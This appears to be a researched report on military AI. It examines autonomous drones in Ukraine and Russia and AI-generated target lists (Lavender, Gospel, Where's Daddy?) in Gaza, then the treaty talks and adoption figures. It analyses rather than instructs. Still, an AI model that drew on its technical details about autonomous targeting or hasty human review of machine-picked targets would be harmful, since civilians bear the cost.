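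The evidence from an earlier case in Libya is no stronger. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones and similar weapons, which could attack without a data link to an operator, had hunted retreating fighters there in 2020. The panel did not establish that a drone operating in that mode had killed anyone, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to choose the target.

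### Russia's V2U

The evidence about Russia is better because Ukraine has some of the Russian drones. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, judges that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". It is the V2U, a winged drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. A petrol-driven version can fly more than 100 kilometres.

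Her main evidence is that the V2Us Ukrainian forces recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or any other means of outside communication. Those recovered in June and July had LTE modems, which connect a device to a mobile phone network, so an operator could have stayed in touch with the drone wherever there was coverage. The later drones did have a laser altimeter for flying low and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to run image recognition in flight. The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a widely available program for finding objects in images.

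If the recovered drones were complete, the missing modem is strong evidence that nobody steered them or approved a target after launch. It is weaker evidence that the software selected the target, because a drone without a link can also fly to coordinates that a person entered beforehand and use its camera only to navigate, as some cruise missiles do. The same computer would work for either job. Bondar also describes a reconnaissance version that lands by parachute, which could store its pictures instead of transmitting them and so not need a modem. She doesn't say how many of the drones lacked modems or which version they were.

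Evidence of how the V2U behaves could fill this gap. Bondar cites a reported attack from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She takes this as a sign that the drones selected targets and made decisions as a group. However, the attack came before Russia is known to have removed the modems, and V2Us recovered one or two months later still had them, so an operator could have seen the gathering and ordered the attack. The group attack was therefore reported for an earlier version of the drone than the one without modems.

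Her account of swarming is more tentative. Observers have seen six or seven V2Us flying at staggered heights with distinctive markings on their wings, and she suggests that the drones recognise one another by these markings instead of by radio, an interpretation she calls "inferential".

Bondar worked from open sources and interviews, mostly with Ukrainian soldiers, and the hardware findings come from Ukrainian technicians and military intelligence. Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia is reckless and that Western chips still reach Russian factories. But an outside engineer could check a wreck for a modem, so the hardware findings would be harder to invent than a story about a test. Russia has probably sent out V2Us that nobody could control in flight. It is less certain that they chose their own targets, though that is the most likely reason to give such a cheap drone a computer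 of that kind.

The finding is compatible with the Institute for the Study of War's (2025) assessment that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently, which was published in June 2025, months before the modem-free V2Us turned up. Autonomous drones can still choose the wrong targets. According to Bondar, the V2U recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion, without classifying what they mean. Such software may pick out a bus as easily as an army truck. Bondar also reports that Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties.

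### Uncrewed operations that people controlled

Some of the most widely reported robot operations in Ukraine involved no autonomous attack. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had for the first time captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. He said the Russian soldiers surrendered and Ukraine had no casualties. He added that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year.

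The Decoder cautioned that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". Operators drove the ground robots by remote control in a similar operation near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024. Nothing in Zelensky's announcement suggests that the machines decided whom to attack.

A ground robot did operate autonomously on a supply run, but only in driving. UA.News reports in *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission* that soldiers of the Lava regiment sent the robot along a 20-kilometre route, and software controlled it for 93 percent of the way. A person took over for one stretch of 1.4 kilometres. The soldiers had scanned the terrain in advance with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and built a three-dimensional map for the robot to follow. They call the run a world first, but the claim comes only from their unit. They want one dispatcher to supervise several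 robots.

A figure like 93 percent can easily mislead because it measures a share of the distance, and the robot had no decision to make about force. An attack drone could be under human control for 99 percent of its flight and still be an autonomous weapon if software selects the target in the last few seconds.

### Why these attacks are hard to verify

An autonomous drone is useful against jamming because it doesn't need a link to its operator, but without that link most of the evidence of an attack is lost. A piloted drone sends back video that its crew can keep, while a drone with no link sends nothing and, if it explodes on its target, usually destroys whatever it stored. Small Wars Journal points out that this makes it hard to check whether an attack was lawful, and easier to deny an unlawful one.

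The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero said its Lancet loitering munition had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, the Magura V7, and other reports said the upgraded Lancet had more capable AI guidance. Ukrainian specialists who studied the strike footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like those of a human pilot. They may be right, but they were judging from the flight path, and other experts could interpret it differently, so the footage doesn't settle whether a human was in control.

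| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies or wreckage at the site | Something struck there | Which weapon did it, and who or what selected the target |
| Video from another drone | The weapon's path and what it hit | Whether a pilot or software was steering |
| A captured drone with no modem | Nobody controlled it after launch | Whether it searched for a target or flew to set coordinates |
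| A copy of its software | What the drone was able to do | Which mode it used on a given day |
| Flight logs with stored images | Which mode ran and what the software detected | Whether the logs are genuine, if one of the warring sides supplies them |
| Testimony from the crew | The orders, and the area they set | Mistakes, and reasons to lie |

An army that broke its own rules has reason to claim falsely that a person approved the strike, and an army that bombed civilians on purpose might prefer to blame the software. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in an individual attack. There may well have been more autonomous attacks than the few reporters have heard about, and some of those few may not have been autonomous.

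### Ukraine's rule and the argument over it

Officially, a Ukrainian operator always decides whether to fire. РБК-Україна reports that Major Danylo Polozhukho of the 21st Unmanned Systems Battalion said a person gives the final command. РБК-Україна describes the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage of intercepting and destroying a target, while dev.ua reports that the ban covers only attacks on enemy personnel.

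The broader version, read literally, would prohibit terminal guidance, which the defence ministry tests and recommends for purchase, so the rule must concern the decision to attack rather than the steering. It is still unclear how the rule applies to long-range drones such as the Hornet, whose software may be finding the targets. The government may also loosen the rule soon. According to Tom's Hardware, officials at the embassy event indicated that the government was discussing more flexibility with defence companies.

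One argument for loosening human control is that Ukraine is short of soldiers against a larger invader, and Russia jams its radio links. Small Wars Journal lists speed, scale and survivability among the advantages that armed forces see in autonomy, and warns that commanders may come to treat removing the human as a practical necessity. Aero Center says that two people could run all 64 of ALITA's interceptors, 70 to 80 percent fewer than otherwise needed, even with an operator giving each final command. If Russia is already using the V2U without an operator, Ukraine also gets nothing in return for its restraint, although its duty to spare civilians does not depend on what the enemy does.

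Fully autonomous drones would give Ukraine an obvious advantage over ordinary radio-controlled ones, but a much smaller advantage over drones with terminal guidance or fibre-optic control, which already get round much of the jamming. Full autonomy would add most where the control link fails before a pilot has found a target.

The objections are partly military. РБК-Україна mentions the danger of hitting Ukraine's own troops or civilians and the very complex planning that a fully autonomous attack requires. Someone has to be sure that an area holds only enemies and will stay that way until the drones arrive, which is hard during a counterattack, when Ukrainian soldiers are moving forward.

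International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The Russians who gave up their position to robots in April 2026 survived because a remote operator could accept their surrender, which a drone that kills everything it sees could not have done.

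Small Wars Journal asks who would answer for an unlawful attack: the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state. In the 2024 test, as Kokhanovskyy describes it, an investigation would have a fairly clear starting point, because someone chose the area and ordered ten drones to attack whatever was in it. An investigator would need to find out what that person knew about who might be there, which is a familiar question in the law of war, including in cases involving artillery. The question is much harder to answer when the software's behaviour is unpredictable, because a commander may not have known what the drones would treat as a target.

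The case for autonomy is strongest for weapons that attack other machines. A Shahed has no crew, approaches too fast for lengthy deliberation, and can kill people in a city if it isn't stopped. The case is less simple for an interceptor such as ALITA, whose makers also intend it for use against helicopters, which carry people.

### What the 2026 review conference decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument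 and recommend its legal status, so a binding protocol remains possible.

A group of experts had already reached consensus on elements for such an instrument. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners urged the conference to spend one year negotiating a protocol based on these elements. Brazil, Austria and five other states formally proposed talks on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and the final text uses "develop" instead.

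Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, which would rule out anything like Terminator mode. LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, while Russia dragged out the talks.

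Supporters could pursue a treaty outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines outside the convention after it had failed to produce a ban. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and they could stay out of a new one as well. Small Wars Journal recommends that Washington instead pursue international standards for testing and accountability, a more modest goal, because adversaries might ignore or circumvent a total ban. Inspectors would have difficulty verifying compliance with either approach, because a software update can allow a drone that needed a pilot's decision to attack without one.

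## Testimony and official statements about AI-generated target lists in Gaza

In Ukraine, outsiders struggle to find out whether software chose a drone's target. In Gaza, the Israeli military and the intelligence officers who criticise it agree that software pointed to possible targets and that people approved the strikes, but they disagree about how carefully those people checked the software's output.

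### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, carried out the main investigations together. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, draws on conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. It describes Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other sites as targets. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. They told him about two more systems, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

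Gospel combines data from many sources and points analysts to places that may have a connection to an armed group. Elliott imagines an example in *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris. If satellite images, phone data and informants' reports repeatedly link a militant to the same address, the software suggests that address, which will often be his family's home. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in an interview that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the machine produced 100 in a day.

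Lavender uses the army's surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The developers supplied data on known members, and the software looks for people who resemble them. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine". The book's examples of suspicious traits include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

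Human Rights Watch identified Lavender's probable method from a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI. It believes the presentation concerned Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The method, "positive unlabelled learning", trains software on known members of militant groups and a much larger group of people who have not been classified. It suits cases where an army has confirmed examples only of militants. But without a set of confirmed civilians, developers cannot directly measure how often the software mistakes a civilian for a militant.

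Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people officers have already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, usually the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military used a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details.

### One name, from data to strike

The hypothetical case of a civil defence worker in Gaza City shows where people made decisions in the first weeks of the war, according to the officers' account. The worker is not a militant but uses a phone that once belonged to one.

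Before anyone looked at an individual man, people had made two decisions that affected his chances of becoming a target. The first was whose data to train Lavender on. An officer who worked with the data-science team told Abraham that the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to flag people like them. The second was how high a rating made someone a target. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said that he and his colleagues were under constant pressure to find more targets and lowered this threshold on days when they ran out.

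When a person's rating was above the threshold, an officer checked that the target was male, for instance by listening to their voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, because the two groups' military wings have no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage. The check could catch an error if the target's phone now belonged to a woman, but not if it belonged to another man. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a target had given to a son, an older brother or some other man.

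An officer then adds him to Where's Daddy?, perhaps along with hundreds of others. Relatively junior officers could do this, and one said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. When the man's phone reaches his home, the software alerts a targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing. Staff compare the number of civilians they expect to kill with the current limit and choose a bomb. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive ones. It would therefore not bomb such a man if he lived in a high-rise, but would destroy a smaller building with everyone inside.

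Aircraft usually bombed these houses at night. Abraham reports that they sometimes bombed a house when the target was not there, because nobody had verified his location in real time.

People acted on this man's name at least four times, when they checked his sex, put him under tracking, marked his house and approved the strike. None of them had to examine why Lavender had rated him highly. Before 7 October the process was slower, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays the officers' interviews with the Guardian. Several people would discuss an individual target, and a legal adviser would sign off on the target.

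### The military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published their fullest reply in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF calls the claim that its systems select targets autonomously "completely false". In its account, Gospel suggests sites that an analyst might research, and Lavender is a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Inclusion in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target. Under the procedure the IDF describes, a trained analyst must examine the sources behind any suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander who did not identify the target then decides whether to strike, and must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage for every strike.

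In January 2025 the IDF also responded to a New York Times article. The newspaper had interviewed more than a hundred people, including three officers who said that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant if Lavender listed him. The IDF (2025) said that it knew of no such cases, that they would breach its protocols, and that the officers might not have known about later checks by commanders. It did accept the newspaper's point that, in some phases of the war, officers often lacked the time or resources for certain methods of estimating civilian casualties.

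| Claim | Who made it | The military's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four of Abraham's six officers | Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack |
| About 10 percent of them were not militants | B. and others, from an internal check of a sample | The army verifies the data regularly; it gives no error rate |
| Officers checked only that a junior target was male, in about 20 seconds | B., about his own work; others confirmed that this was the only check | An analyst must examine each target independently |
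| The army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two officers, one for each figure | No such general authority existed; each strike needs its own assessment |
| It accepted more than 100 for a senior commander, on several occasions | Abraham's officers | It never authorised this for an attack aimed only at one commander |

The Israeli military has also said that Gospel identifies fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Testing this claim would require comparing strikes planned with and without Gospel under the same rules, and the military has published no such comparison.

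### How far the two accounts fit together

The military mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts can be accurate. Elliott tries to reconcile them on this basis. He thinks Israel correctly describes the tools' purpose, but that in the anger and haste after 7 October, staff began using them to validate targets with little further thought. He also notes that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second check.

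Elliott supports this with the pace of the bombing. The Israeli air force announced it had struck 3,600 targets in roughly the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time, which would allow less than 17 minutes of one lawyer's time per target. A military spokesperson gave a lower count of 2,687 targets in the first five days, which would allow about 27 minutes. But the number of lawyers is a guess, and the army had prepared files on many sites before the war.

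In a comment below the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that a lawyer does not have to review every target, and that good targeting needs intelligence and operations staff to work closely together. He also criticised Elliott for treating anonymous claims as fact. Elliott answered that on 8 October Israel had no troops in Gaza who needed urgent air support, so the army could have taken more time. Cox is right that a shortage of lawyers proves little by itself. The pace of the first week is also weak evidence about Lavender, because according to the officers Abraham interviewed, the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war.

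The military's own statements are better evidence for the officers' account. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson said that Gospel allowed the army to use automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, whom Abraham identifies as "Col. Yoav", told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a system that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He did not name the system, but it sounds like more than a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

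The officers were also describing their own part in killings that might be crimes, and people seldom invent such accounts. Not all of them were hostile to the software. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant and must accept some mistakes.

Still, six officers cannot speak for the whole army. They were willing to talk to critical journalists, outsiders cannot check what posts they held because they are anonymous, and each saw only part of the process. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Noah Sylvia writes that procedures probably varied between commanders and parts of Gaza. He considers the facts contested and thinks nobody can fully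 judge them without access to the systems. He nevertheless argues that the army struck too many targets for people to have analysed each one thoroughly, and attributes the hurried checks to automation bias, fatigue and pressure for numbers.

Some officers therefore probably accepted Lavender's ratings with very little checking in the early weeks. Nobody outside the military knows how many strikes began with Lavender, or how many of the dead it had wrongly marked. To find out, an investigator would need the software's logs, the files on individual targets and the commanders' records, all of which Israel holds.

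### What "10 percent" and "20 seconds" amount to

If Lavender marked 37,000 people at once and 10 percent of the marks were wrong, it misidentified 3,700 people. This is not an estimate of deaths, since some of those people will have survived because no strike took place, and families died alongside men whom Lavender had identified correctly.

The 10 percent error rate comes from a check that intelligence staff carried out before the army approved wider use of the software. They examined a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and judged that the software had correctly identified 90 percent as affiliated with Hamas. If the sample was 300, the sampling error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number of errors among the 37,000 people marked could plausibly be between 2,400 and 5,000.

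The changing threshold is a bigger problem than chance. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that the number rose and fell with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. People just above a low threshold resemble known militants less closely, so more of them are likely to be mistakes. An error rate measured at one threshold therefore does not apply at another. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the sample came from a stricter list of 20,000 people with 10 percent errors, and that lowering the threshold added 17,000 people with 30 percent errors. The full list would then contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19 percent.

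It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, police and ministries. If they counted policemen who were not fighters as correct results, the share of civilians on the list could have been well above 10 percent. B. took the figure to mean that one marked person in ten did not belong to the military wing at all, but that may not have been what the staff checked. Nor has anyone explained whether they sampled the list before or after officers removed the women.

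The 10 percent error rate is the share of marked people whom Lavender marked wrongly, which is different from the share of civilians it marked. Out of some 2.3 million residents, 3,700 mistakes mean that it wrongly marked only about one non-militant in 600. Even that low rate produces thousands of mistakes, because Lavender rates a whole population in which militants are rare. The most useful comparison would be with the error rate of human analysts working without Lavender on the same kind of junior target, but nobody has published that rate.

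One reviewer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, assuming no pauses and one check per name. This covers only the check of the target's sex; estimating civilian casualties and planning the strike took further time. B. said he did dozens of the 20-second checks a day, and even 60 would have taken him only 20 minutes.

The army may have had time for longer checks, despite the argument that it did not. If 200 analysts had spent an hour on each name and worked eight hours a day, they would have finished the list in a little over three weeks. +972 Magazine reports that the army's target-production unit, founded in 2019, has hundreds of officers and soldiers. They had other work, and an hour is probably much less than the old procedure took for a senior commander. But an hour is 180 times as long as 20 seconds and might have been enough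 to find out who was using a phone. If the army wanted new targets every day, it would have had to accept a slower start.

### The software and the limits on civilian deaths

Lavender could affect who was on the list, but it did not decide how many other people the army was willing to kill to reach a target. A., an officer Abraham interviewed, described a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians, mostly women and children. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and Lavender was wrong about ten of the 100 men. The dead would include those ten men and 1,000 people who were never targets.

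| Case | Militants killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strikes, ten of them on the wrong man | 90 | 1,010 |
| The army discovers the ten mistakes and cancels those strikes | 90 | 900 |
| It replaces the ten with real militants in similar houses | 100 | 1,000 |
| The limit is five civilians per strike | 0 | 0 |

In this example, software that made no identification errors would save between 10 and 110 of the 1,010 civilians, or at most about a tenth. A limit of five would prohibit all of the strikes, although the army might then attack some of the men elsewhere.

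B.'s testimony offers some evidence that the limit on civilian casualties affected how many strikes were possible. He said the army hardly considered civilian casualties at first, then lowered the limit from 15 to five, which made it "really difficult" to attack because whole families were at home. Later it raised the limit again. Fewer strikes were possible under the lower limit, although the software had not changed. He may not remember the dates exactly, since he also described a limit of 15 in the first week, but the effect he describes is what one would expect from a lower limit.

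The permitted number of deaths was a maximum, so it is weak evidence of the average. Fifteen deaths for each of 37,000 names would come to 555,000, many times the number of people killed in Gaza.

The army also made choices that did not depend on AI. After 7 October, it decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be attacked at home, a practice it had previously reserved for senior commanders. In the first five days of the war, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed were high-rises and public buildings that officers call "power targets". Officers who had worked on such targets in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that the main purpose of bombing them was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. The military said the buildings had legitimate military uses.

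But the limits only partly explain the scale of the bombing, because the army also had to identify junior militants before it could bomb their homes. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. Lavender supplied names, and Where's Daddy? showed when a man was at home, which is also when his family was most likely to be there. The software increased the number of strikes the army could make, and the limits determined how many civilians could die in each one.

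By 10 November 2023 Israel had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day, compared with at most about 120 a day in the 2014 war. The IDF considers such comparisons misleading because this time it aimed to dismantle Hamas completely, not merely to weaken it. That is a reasonable explanation for part of the increase, but it does not explain how the army kept finding targets past the point at which the air force had run out of them in earlier wars, according to officers who served in those wars.

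Any limit also depends on the estimate of how many people are in the building. The IDF acknowledges that it occasionally relied on the share of people who had left a neighbourhood, but says that it also used other information and precautions. If 20 people normally live in a building and half the neighbourhood has left, this method gives an estimate of ten. But if nobody has left that building, all 20 are still there, and displaced relatives may have joined them. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the code of an Israeli military website, including population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the figures. RUSI's Sylvia sees no reason to doubt the accuracy of Israel's casualty estimates, given the quality of its intelligence. Abraham, however, reports that automated software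 miscounted the civilians in homes.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a leaked Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by that point, so named fighters made up about 17 percent of the total. The military disputed the figures. The other 83 percent is only a rough estimate of the civilian share, because the database omits fighters Israel could not identify and the ministry's count omits bodies still under the rubble. The ratio also covers ground fighting and every kind of air strike, so it cannot be used to estimate how often Lavender was wrong.

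### Commercial cloud services and language models

Israel built these three systems itself, but it has also bought computing power and AI from American companies. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen steeply after the war began. Staff used such services to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, and could compare the results with the army's own targeting systems, so a translation error can affect targeting even if the translation software doesn't recommend targets. A month later, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was training its own language model on intercepted Arabic conversations so that analysts could ask it about people under surveillance.

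Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that Israel had used its products to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 kept a vast store of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and that officers had used it to prepare air strikes. Microsoft opened another review, found support for parts of the report, and in September disabled some storage and AI services for one unit of Israel's defence ministry.

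Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's data. From such records, a supplier can learn how much storage a military unit uses and which services it runs, and it can withdraw those services. Microsoft's findings neither confirm nor refute what the officers said about strikes, because business records cannot show whether a particular phone call led to a bombing.

### Whether relying on the tools was lawful

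Human Rights Watch does not regard the tools as autonomous weapons, because a person separately decides whether to attack. The attack must still meet the legal requirements of distinction, precaution and proportionality.

On distinction, Human Rights Watch objects that the law presumes a person to be a civilian, while Lavender rates people as suspicious based on whom they know and how they use their phones. A high rating can be a reason to investigate someone. Human Rights Watch says the army would violate the law if it harmed civilians by acting on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny, and that this could amount to war crimes. The simplest kind of model might flag any man of fighting age with a connection to Hamas, and Elliott calls killing someone solely on such an output "reckless and undeniably criminal".

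The military does not defend that practice, since its own rules prohibit it. The legal disagreement is about what was feasible. The IDF argues that the law judges commanders by the information reasonably available at the time, and that skipping a precaution is not a violation if there was no time for it. This argument is persuasive when the target is a rocket crew about to fire, but weaker when it is a junior militant asleep at home, because the officers said that most of these homes saw no military activity and the army chose when to attack. The law does allow attacks on fighters at home, and a man left alone one night may be fighting the next day, but the army would usually have had time to check more than the target's sex.

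The two sides may even be describing the same rule on proportionality. A. said that officers could bomb a junior militant "even without special permission" if the strike would kill no more than 20 civilians. The IDF says that its thresholds determine only how senior an officer must approve a strike, and that whoever approves it must still judge the individual case. RUSI points out that the United States used a similar cut-off number in Iraq and Afghanistan, though Western militaries tolerated far fewer civilian deaths. A threshold of 20 is compatible with the law if it only determines who must approve a strike, but not if officers treated it as permission to kill up to 20 people without considering the target's value, as A. says they did. The files on individual strikes might show how officers used the threshold, if commanders recorded their reasons.

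## How fast states, companies and armed groups adopted these systems

Israel already had software that recommended targets when the war in Gaza began, while Ukraine and Russia developed AI guidance for drones during their war. The best evidence of how fast they moved comes from Ukraine, which bought about 10,000 confirmed AI-guided drones in 2024 and used more than 10,000 of a single model in three months of 2026. AI use clearly grew a great deal over that time, but we can't calculate a growth rate because the first figure is for purchases and the second is for launches.

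### Ukraine's purchases and use

Ukraine's drone industry first grew mostly without AI. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* (Molloy, 2026), a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Molloy calls this a 900 percent increase, but by her figures output grew 900-fold.

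According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces "began purchasing" 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. Bondar counted only confirmed purchases and told Breaking Defense that the real total might be much higher, though even ten times as many would have been about 5 percent of the drones built.

Bondar also estimated that the military wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, which would have meant about a million. Ukraine had announced no such target, and there seems to be no public count of how many it bought. Khomenko (2025), in *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine's Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems*, reports, citing the Financial Times, that the US-German company Auterion would deliver 33,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025, ten times its earlier shipments. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track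 to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025) gives the defence minister's forecast for all FPV deliveries that year. Auterion's modules would have been enough for about 1 percent of those drones. Ukraine had other suppliers, but equipping half of the drones would have taken about 45 orders of this size.

The defence ministry's later claim that hits using AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September also suggests that Ukraine fell well short. Even if AI guided every hit by September, which nobody claims, and the total number of hits had doubled since January, AI would have guided only a fifth of the hits in January. It therefore very probably guided far fewer than half of Ukraine's drone hits at the end of 2025. The share of drones bought with AI guidance could have been higher, because units may have kept some of them in storage or flown them by hand.

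Ukraine's Ministry of Defence now wants every drone on the front line to have computer vision and AI, according to its *Smart weapons*. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones.

The largest figure for 2026 is for the Hornet, a fixed-wing loitering munition that Ukraine has used against Russian supply convoys. A defence source told Janes on 2 September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The source is anonymous, and the number is high. At that rate Ukraine would use 40,000 Hornets a year, and Axe puts its entire output of mid-range attack drones at tens of thousands a year.

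Janes also cites a Russian security source who told the state news agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones fly themselves along pre-programmed routes, while operators still actively control some of those aimed at high-value targets. This supports the claim that the drones navigate by themselves, but it is little evidence of whether AI finds their targets.

### Why the figures do not form one series

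These figures don't form a yearly series because they cover different things. The 2024 figure covers drones bought, Auterion's covers add-on computers that one supplier planned to deliver, and the Hornet's covers one model after launch. The ministry's figure of more than 70 AI-based systems is a count of designs, so a design with ten units in service counts the same as one with 10,000.

The totals needed to calculate a percentage also vary. For 2025, the forecast was three million FPV drones delivered, while Molloy's figure is 4.5 million produced. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) gives a figure of 10 million drones a year, but this is factory capacity, not orders. The same 33,000 modules would be 1.1, 0.7 or 0.3 percent of these totals, respectively. Some totals are also doubtful. Molloy writes that Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024, or 120,000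 over the year, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly 2 million it built.

Official announcements usually cover all drones. In October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that its procurement agency had contracted for 300 percent more drones so far that year than in all of 2025, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони у 2026 році законтрактувало на 300 більше дронів ніж торік* (2026). FPV contracts had grown by 54 percent. Neither figure counts drones with AI separately.

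Ukraine's drone approvals allow one nearly like-for-like comparison over time. Ukraine approved 140 drone designs for military use in the first nine months of 2024, according to CSIS, and 650 in 2026 up to 22 September, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026). The pace of approval rose between four- and fivefold in two years. Of the 650 designs, 231 used fibre-optic cable, which means that much of the new effort against jamming went into a technology that needs no AI.

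### How Ukraine shortened the cycle

Ukrainian companies could add AI guidance without designing new aircraft. They put the software on a small computer, sometimes with its own camera, in a module that CSIS describes as usually smaller than a bar of soap. The same module can go into an FPV drone, a ground robot or a gun turret. Most developers began with free, publicly available vision models and retrained them on footage from the war.

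One such module, AURA AI, comes from the Estonian-Ukrainian company DOD Solution. The drone maker TAF Industries fitted it to its Kolibri 10 drone and tested the combination with two brigades, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. The software draws rectangles around possible targets that a pilot might miss, and the drone homes in on the target after the pilot confirms the attack. Units can now buy the module on Brave1 Market, a government website that lists 46 AI products.

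The Pentagon paid $50 million for 33,000 Auterion modules, or about $1,500 each if the price covered nothing else. That is several times the cost of a basic FPV drone, and more than The Fourth Law says its own module costs.

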